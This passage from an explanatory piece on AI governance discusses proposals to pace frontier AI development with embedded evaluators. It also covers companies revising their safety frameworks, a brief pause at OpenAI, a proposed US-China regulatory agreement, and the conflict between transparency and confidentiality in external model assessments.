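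Some leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI now take a position in between. In September 2026 they called for "pacing the frontier", with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Pacing would let development continue at a speed that safety work can match, but it needs agreed points at which companies would slow down or stop, and a reason to think they would do so. Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed the old risk thresholds. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that a leading company will stop to deal with a specific failure, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

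An agreement between governments could remove that pressure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends one in *Plan A*. Under this plan, as described in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI, so that each could take the time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other would race ahead. Almost everything that any AI researcher could see would be public, and the two countries could agree to ban work that looked dangerous. Safety researchers would have far better evidence than they have now, but companies would have to reveal what they most want to keep secret. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, it said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers.
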